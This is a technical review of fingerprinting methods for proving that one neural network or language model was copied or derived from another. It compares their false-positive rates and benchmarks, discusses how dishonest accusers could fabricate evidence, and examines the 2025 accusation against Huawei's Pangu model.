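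The 5% is also the mean of the false-positive rates that Godinot and colleagues calculate for each protected model. With four protected models, rates of 20% for one and zero for the others would average 5%, but the owner of the first model would accuse one honest developer in five.

Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and ModelDiff and SAC sometimes got worse between 100 and 400. Godinot and colleagues suggest that with more inputs, the similarities among each model's answers increase whether or not it is stolen, which brings independent models closer to the protected one.

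They also measured how far apart the stolen and independent models in each benchmark were, by the share of the protected model's mistakes on which the suspect model gave a different answer. The two groups overlapped a lot in ModelReuse. In SACBench, which SAC's developers created, they were well separated and varied little. A low error rate on SACBench may therefore partly reflect a lack of independent models that are hard to tell from stolen ones.

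Godinot and colleagues list MetaV and Peng and colleagues' contrastive encoder as detectors that train queries or scorers jointly, but they did not run either one. Their comparison therefore does not show whether a learned detector would beat the simple rule on the same models.

### Later tests and benchmarks

Two later papers tested the shared-mistakes rule on larger test sets, and it did less well. In the AnaFP paper, Yang and colleagues used 120 stolen and 120 independent models. The rule's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.723, fifth of seven methods. For distilled copies it was 0.616, not far above chance. On three other datasets, its overall AUC was between 0.80 and 0.85.

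In *IrisFP*, the rule's result depended on the protected model. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.710 for a ResNet-18 (fourth of five methods) and 0.860 for a MobileNet-V2 (second of five). But *IrisFP* may not have tested the same rule, because it describes the method as generating adversarial examples from misclassified inputs, whereas the original rule uses those inputs unchanged. Both papers also include the universal-perturbation queries of Peng and colleagues, which had a higher AUC than the rule for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

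For language models, the main shared benchmark in these papers is LeaFBench. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes it as a set of 149 models built on seven pretrained foundation models, in which a detector has to distinguish a source model and its derivative from an unrelated pair. *SetPrint* (2026) uses it with 13 source models and reports two measures that focus on the false-positive rates that matter for accusations: the share of derivatives caught at a rate of 1%, and the area under the curve for rates of 0 to 5% only.

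Thirteen sources and 149 targets can form up to 1,937 pairs, most of them unrelated. These pairs are far from independent, because each target appears in up to 13 of them and many targets share a foundation model. One unusual model could cause several false positives, and a family of similar models could cause many. The pairs therefore measure a false-positive rate of 1% less reliably than the same number of independent pairs would.

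LeaFBench also tests detectors on related pairs that consist of a source and a model derived from it, whereas the owner of a fine-tuned model would want to know whether someone copied the fine-tuned model itself. If two companies independently fine-tune the same public model, neither has stolen from the other, but a detector that is very good at recognising the common source could still accuse one of copying the other.

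## Accusers who arrange the evidence

Researchers have so far measured false-positive rates by following their own methods honestly, so the rates don't cover queries chosen to incriminate a model. A dishonest accuser can look for such queries and submit only those.

An accuser who uses a learned detector chooses the reference models as well as the queries. The accuser could use only unrelated networks as examples of independent models, and this selection could look like carelessness. The verifier might then flag every competitor. The accuser also supplies the verifier. A judge can look at a picture and its label, but cannot tell by inspecting a network with thousands of weights what leads it to classify a model as stolen.

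### The accuser, the suspect and the judge

Liu and colleagues describe ownership disputes in a general form that covers both fingerprints and watermarks. An *accuser* claims that another developer, the *suspect*, has a model derived from the accuser's, and a *judge* decides. The claim consists of a set of inputs, the answers the accuser expects, and any other material the method needs, such as a trained classifier.

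The accuser also makes a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string calculated from the accuser's identity, the model and the evidence. The accuser publishes the string with a reliable date, for example on a public bulletin board, and cannot change the model or the evidence afterwards without the judge noticing. In a dispute, the judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

- The accuser's model gives the expected answers to a large enough share of the inputs.
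- The suspect's model does too.
- The commitment matches the accuser's model and evidence.
- The accuser's commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has made one.

Most published methods do not require a dated commitment. Liu and colleagues added this requirement to make false claims as difficult as possible, because it stops an accuser from studying the suspect's model and then producing evidence to match. In their framework, the accuser must prepare the evidence before the suspect's model exists, without knowing its architecture or settings, and needs only training data of the same kind as the suspect's.

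### Evidence that fits every model

Evidence of copying is good if the accuser's model and its copies give the expected answers and independent models do not. The judge's four checks involve only the accuser's model and the suspect's, so they never test whether independent models would give the same answers, and evidence that fits every model trained for the task will pass.

An accuser can arrange false evidence because an input altered to mislead one model, for example by a universal perturbation, often misleads others. Lukas and colleagues discard queries that also mislead independent models, but a dishonest accuser would keep them. These queries would look much like honest ones, which are also slightly altered images with wrong labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples from transferring between models, which is an unsolved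 problem.

### Tests on six methods

Liu and colleagues surveyed 11 watermarks and five fingerprints and argued that all 16 fit the framework. They then made false claims with six of them: four watermarks, the fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues, and dataset inference. They targeted classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes. They also targeted Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service whose architecture and training data they did not know, and tested it on facial features.

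The table shows the results for the two fingerprinting methods. For the method of Lukas and colleagues, the score is the percentage of 100 queries on which the suspect model gave the answer the accuser wanted. For dataset inference, it is the normalised difference between private and public images. The threshold is the highest produced by the three rules described earlier.

| Suspect model | Lukas: threshold | Lukas: false claim | Dataset inference: threshold | Dataset inference: false claim |
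|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 94.3 to 99.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 to 100 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 46.0 | 72.6 to 93.7 | 76.5 | 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 36.0 | 68.4 | 20.0 | 99.9 |

The false claims passed every threshold for both methods, and the mixed threshold for all four watermarks. Liu and colleagues write that the claims failed the stricter extracted threshold for only one watermark, but their figures show a second exception. On CIFAR-10, a false claim with the watermark DAWN reached 69.3%, below the 76% threshold, when the two models had different architectures and training data.

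The clearest case is dataset inference on Amazon's Rekognition. The score was 0.0 with unaltered evidence, which would have cleared Amazon, and 99.9 with arranged evidence. On CIFAR-10, dataset inference already made false accusations with unaltered evidence, so arranging the evidence could make little difference.

An accuser can make a false claim without a particularly good model or much computing. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could pass all the mixed thresholds against a suspect model that was 86.3% accurate. Preparing the evidence took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's own models. The accuser can reuse the same evidence against many suspects.

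The paper's statement that false claims always succeed is based on seven combinations of accuser's and suspect's models, all image classifiers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely, because an accuser may have nothing similar to train on, but they did not test this.

### Were any learned verifiers attacked?

Liu and colleagues did not attack MetaV, one of the 16 surveyed methods, in their experiments. They describe it as an extension of Lukas and colleagues' method that adds a verifier, and argue that the same kind of false claim would work if the accuser took the verifier into account. This description is not quite accurate, because MetaV's queries are not mislabelled images. The experiments with adversarial examples are therefore only indirect evidence about MetaV. The gap in the judge's checks still applies, and may be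 easier to exploit because the accuser trains the verifier.

The only learned scorer in the experiments was the regressor in dataset inference, which the accuser trained on altered images. The experiments therefore show that an accuser can use a trained scorer to falsely accuse an independent model. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues attacked a detector that judges whole fingerprints, such as MetaV's verifier or the encoder of Peng and colleagues, so the resistance of such detectors to false claims is unmeasured.

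### A target fixed in advance

Shao and colleagues made false claims using three methods that compare patterns in models' outputs instead of counting wrong labels. They chose unusually easy images, on which independent models tend to agree. The table gives average distances from the accuser's model, and a lower distance makes a model look more like a copy.

| Method and data | Independent models, ordinary images | Independent models, arranged images | Real copies |
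|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| ZestOfLIME, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| ZestOfLIME, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods would classify the independent models as copies. The average distances clearly support this only for ModelDiff, where the independent models ended up closer to the accuser's model than real copies were. For ZestOfLIME, the arranged images closed about three quarters of the gap between independent models and real copies. SAC's distances hardly changed because the method already barely separated the two groups.

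FIT-Print attributes the weakness to the test these methods use, which checks whether two models respond similarly. Many different responses count as similar, so an accuser has many ways to succeed. In FIT-Print's method, before any dispute, the owner registers the model, the queries and the picture that the answers must encode. To make a false claim, an accuser would need queries that make an unknown model's answers encode that picture.

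This is harder, but may not be hard enough, since adversarial examples designed to produce one specific answer transfer less well than those designed to produce any wrong answer, but can still transfer. Two of the watermarks that Liu and colleagues attacked also require specific wrong labels, and independent models gave those labels on 68% to 100% of the queries. *SELF* makes the same objection to FIT-Print.

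In FIT-Print's own tests, an honest owner's fingerprint flagged none of the independent models in 144 comparisons, while MetaV flagged 4.8%. The comparisons reuse 48 models derived from only four originals, so they cover less variety than 144 unrelated models would. Shao and colleagues then acted as a dishonest accuser and optimised the queries on several independent models at once. The error rates of independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This is direct evidence that FIT-Print resists dishonest accusers, but it covers only one form of attack.

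The mathematical guarantee is weaker here. Shao and colleagues apply their one-in-a-billion limit to false claims as well, reasoning that an accuser who knows nothing about the suspect's model can match each bit only by chance. But such an accuser can still know how models for the task generally behave, and if that improves the odds on each bit, the limit no longer holds. Shao and colleagues say that they have no formal proof of resistance.

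The accuser also chooses the picture. Shao and colleagues tested a tick, a file with a pen, and random noise. A registry would have to reject any picture that unrelated models tend to produce.

### Committing before the suspect exists

A dated commitment protects developers who register their models before the accuser does, and it stops the accuser from tailoring evidence to a finished model. Waheed and colleagues rely on registration to deal with dishonest accusers and study only dishonest suspects. Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that registration is not enough, because their false claims did not depend on seeing the suspect's model first.

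With language models, committing to a fingerprint early can even help the accuser. *RAFP* (2025) describes *front-running*, in which an accuser publishes a fingerprint online and another developer unknowingly collects it as training data. The developer's model may then learn the accuser's answers, and the accuser's commitment will be older than the model. The researchers simulated this by training a model on one fingerprint until it always gave the expected answer. This shows that a model can learn a planted fingerprint, but not how often that would happen in ordinary training on web data. *RAFP* recommends using longer fingerprints and removing duplicates from training data.

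*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) proposes settling disputes in favour of whoever can show a fingerprint on the earliest public version of a model. This rule helps when a thief adds a second fingerprint to a stolen model, but it would not help a victim of front-running, whose earliest version already contains the accuser's fingerprint.

Commitments are also largely unavailable in practice. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the registry they need does not exist. They suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one. Without a commitment, an accuser can query a product already on the market and prepare evidence against that model alone.

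### A judge who makes or checks the evidence

Liu and colleagues propose, but did not test, having the judge generate the queries so that the accuser cannot choose them. For most fingerprints, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, because the queries are generated from the finished model and the owner needs to commit only to that model beforehand. They point out that the approach fails for dataset inference, which uses the accuser's own training data, because the accuser could have altered the data in advance. *iSeal* (2025) includes a similar rule for language models, under which only the judge holds and sends the prompts.

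Other fingerprints may have a similar weakness. The judge would derive the queries from the accuser's model, so an accuser could influence the queries by manipulating that model. Liu and colleagues raise this risk in a different context, *verifiable computation*, a cryptographic technique that would let an accuser prove that a program produced the queries as specified. To rule out manipulation, the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which they think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

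A learned detector would also need a neutral party to choose the reference models and train the verifier. Otherwise the accuser could bias the verifier even if the judge had chosen the queries. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues tested this safeguard. Most of the work would be making the reference models. An encoder might take less work to provide, because Peng and colleagues' encoder also worked to some extent for a second protected model. A neutral party could perhaps train one encoder per task before any dispute.

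A more radical safeguard is to use no queries. The fingerprint in *SELF* comes only from the models' weights, so the accuser has no inputs to arrange. *SELF* describes an attempt to retrain Llama2-7B until its fingerprint resembled that of the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. The distance between the fingerprints stayed at about 53, more than twice the threshold of 24, while the model lost most of its usefulness. But the method requires access to both models' weights, and it is unlikely to detect a copy trained only on another model's answers. The distilled models in its tests matched the base models whose weights they had started from, which doesn't show that the method can match a student to its teacher.

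### Independent models that the accuser has never seen

To close the gap in the four checks, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject the claim if the evidence makes all of them look stolen. They consider this more effective than a cryptographic proof, but did not test it.

The rule is lenient if it rejects evidence only when all the models look stolen. Suppose each independent model has a 60% chance of looking stolen. If the judge has five models and the results are independent, all five will look stolen only 8% of the time, so the rule will usually not reject the evidence.

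Ranking the suspect among the judge's models, as in the earlier test, would be stricter, because evidence that fits every model would raise the scores of the judge's models too. If the accuser fixed the evidence in advance, the chance of a false accusation with 19 suitable models would be at most one in 20, however the accuser designed the evidence.

The accuser could exploit a mismatch between the judge's models and real products. For example, if the judge trains models only from scratch, the accuser could target a public model that many competitors fine-tune. The accuser could also try the evidence on many products and accuse only the developer of the best match.

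The test requires a commitment. Without one, the accuser can produce evidence that fits only the suspect's model, and the judge's models will seem to confirm the accusation. The judge's models must also stay secret. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who learned enough about them could craft evidence that makes those models look independent, so the judge should limit the number of claims or make claims costly.

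Liu and colleagues tested only one safeguard, and the suspect has to apply it. They used adversarial training to make a CIFAR-10 classifier harder to mislead, and the false claim's score fell from 94.3% to 32.5%. That is below the mixed threshold of 57.5% for the fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues, but still above the 29% threshold for one of the watermarks. Innocent developers would have to accept lower accuracy, which fell from 86.3% to 83.1% in this test, and training that takes three to 30 times as long. Adversarial training could also increase the risk of an accidental accusation, since Yang and Lai found that it made innocent models match the protected one more often.

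### Evidence from outside the model

Peng and colleagues recognise that somebody could misuse their method to draw an ordinary provider into a lawsuit. They write that an audit by a trustworthy third party could eliminate this concern, but do not specify what the auditor should check. An auditor who only reran the accuser's encoder on the accuser's images would get the same result. Peng and colleagues also recommend guarding against remaining false positives with further evidence gathered through social engineering, which generally means obtaining information from people. They did not test either the audit or the use of this further evidence.

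Outside evidence helps against a dishonest accuser only if the accuser does not control it. Logs of suspicious queries usually come from the accuser's own servers. An innocent developer's training records may help the defence, but a judge cannot simply trust those either. Liu and colleagues discuss *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model and the data used between them, so that a judge can retrace the training. They cite later work showing that somebody can forge such a record with less work than the original training took. Records held by a third party, such as a cloud provider's log of when the suspect's training ran, would be harder for either side to falsify.

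## Learned detectors for language models

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a detector cannot compare two models label by label, as it can with image classifiers. The wording also changes from one request to the next, because the model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance that a 50-token answer contains only the most likely tokens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even an exact copy will therefore rarely repeat the original's answer word for word. An operator can change the answers further without changing the weights, for instance by adding a *system prompt*, hidden instructions that precede the user's question.

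It is also harder to say which models are independent, because two honest developers can easily end up with closely related ones. Most developers train on much of the same web text, some of which other language models wrote. Many start from a public model instead of training one from scratch. A company typically releases a *pretrained* model, which only continues text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, which answers questions. Other developers then fine-tune either one, compress it, or merge its weights with those of a related model.

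### Naming the model behind a service

LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2025, identifies a language model from its written answers. The tester sends a service eight fixed prompts, some of which ask the model about itself or try to provoke a refusal. A text-embedding model turns each prompt and its answer into vectors. A small neural network, the *inference model*, takes all eight pairs together and predicts which model wrote the answers. Its training data includes answers under many system prompts and sampling settings, so that it learns to ignore these differences. LLMmap recognised 42 models with more than 95% accuracy.

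This version can only choose from its list of 42 models, and its probabilities for them add up to 1, so it attributes a new developer's model to someone else. The contrastive version, an encoder trained with a contrastive loss, has no fixed list. To add a model, the tester averages the encoder's vectors for it over many prompt settings, without retraining the network. The detector then matches a suspect to the nearest average, or reports no match if all the averages are too far away.

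Naming the model behind a service is different from proving that one model was derived from another. A company may pay for access to a model and build a product on it, so a correct match is not evidence of theft. A thief's fine-tuned copy is in a sense a new model, and a detector built for naming may be right to treat it as one. LLMmap gives every model its own label, so if the training set contains two versions from one family, the classifier learns to tell them apart even though one derives from the other. Peng and colleagues gave the protected model and its copies the same label, which suits a test of derivation better.

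### A strict test of derivation

*Stemma* tested whether LLMmap and three other methods could detect that one model was derived from another, using 56 public models in seven families. Each family has a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned one, and six variants made by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or distillation. The researchers used the 14 pretrained and instruction-tuned models as sources and compared each with the 55 other models. This gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones.

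The table shows the share of related pairs that each method detected at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. For the last column, every model received plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat services normally add.

| Method | All sources | Instruction-tuned sources | All sources, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 10.2% | 38.8% | 4.1% |
| LLMPrint (optimised prompts) | 7.1% | 14.3% | 8.2% |
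| Next-token agreement | 19.4% | 32.7% | 81.6% |
| ZeroPrint (reaction to changed words) | 19.4% | 46.9% | 13.3% |
| Stemma | 87.8% | 85.7% | 89.8% |

LLMmap caught none of the relatives of the pretrained sources. Those sources answered plain prompts, while most of the suspects answered through a chat format, and this difference evidently affected the answers more than shared ancestry did. It cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the mismatch made LLMmap's score worse, while it quadrupled the score for next-token agreement, which Nikolić and colleagues use in their provenance test. The researchers used LLMmap's published encoder without retraining it. That encoder had learned to identify models, mostly from chat-style answers, so the test shows how poorly this skill transfers to detecting derived models. A contrastive encoder trained with family labels might do better.

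Stemma's own method does not train a network. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps those on which the source model consistently picks the same wrong option, whatever order the options are in, and an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, rarely picks that option. It then gives the suspect model the 40 best questions, each with the options in four different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source model's.

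The choice of questions strongly affects how many related pairs the method catches. It caught 14% with 40 random questions and 44% with random questions that the source got wrong. Filtering for consistency and rarity raised this to 67%, and ranking the remaining questions raised it to 88%. Godinot and colleagues' rule for image classifiers, which looks for shared mistakes, therefore also works for language models if the owner chooses the mistakes carefully.

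These figures depend on a small number of models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a method may flag at most six of the 672 unrelated pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each suspect appears in 12 of them and the two sources in each family are close relatives. The pairs cover only 42 combinations of a source family and a different suspect family, with 16 pairs in each. If the 16 verdicts in each combination always agreed, the test would in effect contain 42 observations, and even zero false positives would show only that the true rate was probably below 7%.

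The average also doesn't show the error rate on the most difficult cases. Three of the seven families are Alibaba's Qwen models, which have similar architectures and training recipes, and 96 of the 672 pairs are between these families. If all six permitted false positives fell among those 96, the false-positive rate would be about 6% for the pairs that most resemble a real dispute over similar models.

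The definition of a related pair is also too broad to support an accusation of theft. Two models count as related if they belong to the same family, whichever came first. When the source is an instruction-tuned model, a method therefore gets credit for flagging the pretrained model that the source was made from. Like LeaFBench, the test measures only whether a method can recognise a family.

LLMPrint scored low partly because the researchers tested a reduced version of it. They estimated that the full method would take over 240 days on one graphics processor, so they used 100 prompts instead of 300 and 200 optimisation steps per prompt instead of 1,000. LLMPrint's developers had reported much better results.

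### Choices between two words

LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, turns open-ended text into a series of choices between two words. Each prompt asks the model to output a random word and ends with a suffix that the owner optimises. The aim is for the protected model to prefer one word of a chosen pair as its first token, but only slightly. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's raw scores for the two words, the main part of the objective is to minimise

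−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻|,

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The first term rewards a larger lead for the preferred word, and the second penalises it. A further term discourages suffixes that make other words too likely.

For α below 0.5, the two main terms balance when the lead is log((1 − α)/α). With α = 0.25, for example, the model would choose the preferred word three times as often as the other. A narrow preference is more distinctive, for the same reason that IPGuard places its queries near a decision boundary, but it is harder to detect from text alone. With α = 0.45, the model would favor the preferred word by only 55 to 45. If it always answered with one of the two words, the less preferred word would appear more often in about 13% of tests with 100 samples each.

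With 300 prompts, each model gets a string of 300 preferences. The owner counts how many match the protected model's and sets the threshold using models not derived from it. The test covered five base models and 693 variants. The table shows the average share of derived models that the method caught and the highest false-positive rate among the five base models.

| Access to the suspect | Fine-tuned and similar | Quantised | Highest false-positive rate |
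|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 94.7% | 91.8% | 0.6% |
| Text only | 92.1% | 88.4% | 1.5% |

Both rows use the same prompts, so they give a fairly clean comparison of access levels. Text-only access did about three percentage points worse. It also took 100 samples per prompt, or 30,000 queries in all, and 28 minutes instead of 14 seconds. In a test with one base model, a service that returned only its 20 most likely tokens was almost as useful as one that returned all the probabilities.

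LLMmap did badly here too. With Llama-3-8B as the protected model, it flagged 79% of the fine-tuned copies and 8% of the fine-tuned independent models. Among quantised models, it flagged a larger share of the independent models (56%) than of the copies (33%).

LLMPrint reports low false-positive rates across many models, but these models came from few families. For each base model, the independent models were all variants of the other four bases. The results also don't cover a protected model that was fine-tuned from a public one.

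### Letting the owner's models read the text

TOPF, the detector from Yang and colleagues (a different team from LiteGuard's), needs only text from the suspect model. The owner asks the suspect 20 ordinary questions on topics such as mathematics and programming. The protected model and three public reference models then each calculate the probability of every token in each answer. This gives a table with four rows and up to 1,024 columns. If the suspect is a copy, the protected model should assign its text higher probabilities than the reference models do.

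An encoder turns each table into a vector. Yang and colleagues train it with a supervised contrastive loss on 6,000 answers that the protected and reference models wrote, with a separate label for each model. Unlike LLMmap's training, this cannot push relatives apart, because the training set contains no relatives of the protected model. The average vector for each model becomes its *centre*. If z is the suspect's average vector, c₀ the protected model's centre and cₘ the centre of model *m*, the score is

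cos(z, c₀) × exp(κ cos(z, c₀)) / Σₘ exp(κ cos(z, cₘ)),

where the sum includes the protected model and κ controls how sharply the method distinguishes between centres. The fraction measures whether the suspect is closer to the protected model than to the references, and the first factor measures whether it is close at all.

Both parts of the score are needed to protect an honest developer whose model resembles none of the four models. Suppose κ is 10 and the suspect has a cosine of 0.3 with the protected model and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the references. The fraction is 0.61, which on its own would make the protected model look like the most likely source. Multiplying it by the cosine with the protected model, 0.3, reduces the score to 0.18.

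The next table gives the share of derived models detected at a false-positive rate of 3%. The likelihood column uses only the protected model's probabilities, without references or an encoder. The first three models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

| Protected model | LLMmap | Likelihood alone | TOPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 72% | 93% |
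| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 63% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 71% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | not reported | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% | not reported | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41% | not reported | 87% |

The references and the learned encoder together raised detection on reasoning models by about 20 percentage points over plain likelihood. Yang and colleagues did not test the references without the encoder, for instance by subtracting one model's log-probabilities from another's, so the encoder may account for only some of the gain.

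TOPF performed nearly as well as a method that reads the suspect's full output probabilities. That method detected 94% of the models derived from DeepSeek's model and 83% of those derived from Qwen3-8B. When the suspect returned only its top 20 scores, the full-probability method fell almost to chance, because it looks for a pattern across the whole vocabulary. The same restriction hardly affected LLMPrint, which compares two words that it has already made likely.

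TOPF failed on merged models. For DeepSeek's model, the AUC on merged copies was 0.114, so an independent model usually scored higher than a merged copy.

TOPF's result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also shows that a detector can separate the two groups of models perfectly by score and still give wrong verdicts. The AUC was 1.000, so a perfect threshold existed. Yang and colleagues separately tested a threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores in a validation set, and only 89.1% of the resulting verdicts on new models were correct. They do not report how many of the errors were false accusations.

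Judging by the paper's lists, the independent suspects for each model were variants of the other two models of its type, so none was closely related to it. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a fine-tuned Llama, but its independent suspects descend from Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. A Llama fine-tuned by another developer would have been a much harder test.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these error rates depend on researchers knowing which models are related, which they mostly learn from what developers publish about their own models. This works fairly well for fine-tuning and quantisation, which developers of public models usually declare. Distillation is harder to trace because the student may have its own architecture and weights, and its developer may not say which model generated the training text.

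Even a declared case can be ambiguous. The name of one Mistral variant in *Stemma*'s collection identifies its teacher as a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The test counts the variant as related to Mistral, whose weights it inherited, and as unrelated to all the Qwen sources. None of those sources is the actual teacher, but if a detector linked the variant to one of them because it picked up a trace of Qwen in the variant's answers, the test would count a false positive.

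Recent work on distillation detection involves the same uncertainty. Rawat and colleagues set their threshold using models of known origin. Chen and Du made all their stolen models themselves, so they knew which ones were stolen, but their suspects were less realistic. Commercial models are realistic suspects, but outsiders seldom have a confirmed answer to check a detector's verdict against, and an AI company's public accusation is not confirmation.

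Mislabeled models can harm either the owner or an honest developer. Suppose an owner sets a threshold using 100 supposedly independent models, two of which are undeclared students of the protected model. To keep the apparent false-positive rate at 1%, the owner must place the threshold above at least one of those students, and may then miss others like it. The opposite mistake is to label an honest model as a known student, perhaps because its developer collected web text containing a famous chatbot's phrases and the model repeats them. A detector that learns from this example will flag other models trained on the same web text.

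### Comparing weights with a trained network

Direct access to the weights removes the problems of wording and sampling. *SELF* takes its fingerprint from the four weight matrices in each of a model's first eight attention layers, the layers that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A thief can disguise these matrices without changing the model's answers. If the query matrix is Q and the key matrix is K, for example, the model uses only the product QKᵀ. Replacing Q with QC and K with KC⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix C, changes both matrices and leaves the product alone:

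(QC)(KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

The method therefore records the products' largest *singular values*, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in its main directions, and the largest *eigenvalues* of related products. Reordering a model's internal dimensions does not change these values either. The fingerprint contains 8,192 of them.

A neural network called SimNet then scores the fingerprint. For each protected model, it learns from that model, one fine-tuned copy and three unrelated models. To get more examples, the researchers make 12 altered versions of each model by adding noise to the weights, deleting rows or columns, and setting random weights to zero.

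SimNet was tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B, with a threshold of 0.5. All the derived models scored above 0.96, and the ten unrelated models for each base model scored below 0.30, so there were no false positives. But three of each ten had been in SimNet's training set, and these all scored exactly 0.0050, the target value set by the paper's label smoothing. The highest scores among the unrelated models came from those that were not in the training set. For Llama2-7B, four of these seven models scored between 0.19 and 0.29.

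Those scores are still well below the threshold, but each detector was tested on only seven new models. Even if none is flagged, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 35%. The choice of models also made the test easier. The unrelated models for Llama2-7B included an older Qwen model, but those for Qwen2.5-7B did not, although one would have been more informative there. The reported pruning and fine-tuning attacks used only derived models, so they do not show whether an unrelated model would keep its low score after the same changes.

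#### Does REEF accuse independent models?

*SELF* also warns that an earlier method, REEF, has a high risk of false positives. REEF runs the same texts through two models and records the internal activations each text produces. It then measures how similar the texts' activations are to each other within each model and compares the two patterns. The score rises towards 1 when texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

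The warning rests on seven models unrelated to Llama2-7B. Their scores depended heavily on which texts the researchers used:

| Texts | REEF scores of the seven unrelated models |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43 to 0.52 |
| ToxiGen (statements about social groups) | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59 to 0.68 |

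Two unrelated models may well represent film reviews in similar ways, since both have to encode whether a review is positive. But these scores would lead to false accusations only if the threshold were low. Fine-tuned and pruned copies of Llama2-7B scored at least 0.92, so a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged those copies and none of the seven unrelated models on any set of texts.

FuseLLM-7B started from Llama2-7B's weights and learned from the output probabilities of two teacher models, OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. REEF's published scores were 0.67 for OpenLlama2-7B and 0.62 for MPT-7B. A threshold of 0.67 would have detected the link to OpenLlama2-7B but also flagged two of the seven unrelated models on the film reviews. A threshold low enough to detect both links would have flagged four of the seven.

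This comparison may be unfair to REEF, because the teachers' published scores and the unrelated models' scores may come from different texts. When the researchers remeasured the teachers on the film reviews, the teachers scored 0.64 and 0.73, which overlaps with the unrelated models' scores. But the researchers remeasured them only on the three sets of texts where unrelated models scored highest. They did not report the teachers' scores on TruthfulQA, where even a score of 0.4 would have stood out. The experiment shows that REEF's threshold has to depend on the texts, but it does not measure a false-positive rate. SimNet avoided false positives here, but it also missed both teachers, scoring them 0.02 and 0.01.

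In Yang and colleagues' comparison, REEF caught between 73% and 92% of the derived models for five of the six protected models, and 49% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at a false-positive rate of 3%. TOPF, which uses only text, caught every model derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so an owner with full access to the weights can still do worse than one who reads only text.

### The accusation against Huawei

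The July 2025 accusation against Huawei also relied on weights, but it used a hand-designed statistic instead of a trained network. HonestAGI's *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each layer for each type of attention matrix, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. It then measures the correlation between two models' curves. The correlation between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.927, and the paper concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's rather than training it from scratch.

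Huawei's laboratory denied building Pangu Pro by further training another manufacturer's model, and said its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used. Some shared code would be consistent with this statement, but would not by itself make the weights similar.

Independently trained models can also have a high correlation, because correlation measures only whether two curves rise and fall together. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 12, 13, 15 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise steadily. If common training methods tend to make weights more spread out in later layers, independent models will share that trend. The lower correlations of most of HonestAGI's other pairs suggest that the trend alone does not usually produce a value as high as 0.927, but they do not show how often it might, especially for two large models with similar designs. The choice of pair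 also matters, because twenty unrelated models form 190 pairs, and the most similar pair will look unusual even if nobody copied a model.

Yang and colleagues later tested the statistic on other models. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it detected 83% to 92% of the derived models, about as many as the more elaborate weight-based methods, so it carries information about descent. But when the threshold was chosen on separate validation models, it was wrong in 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the protected model. As with TOPF, the paper does not report false accusations and missed copies separately.

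Even a precise error rate from that test would not apply directly to Pangu. The derived models in the test were fine-tuned, merged or quantised versions with essentially the same architecture as their source, whereas HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had expanded an ordinary model into a *mixture of experts*, which has many parallel sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. A relevant test would need known examples of such expansions, as well as independently trained models of similar size and depth. Without such a test, the correlation is a reason to investigate the two models, but Huawei's training records would be more direct evidence of where Pangu's weights came from.
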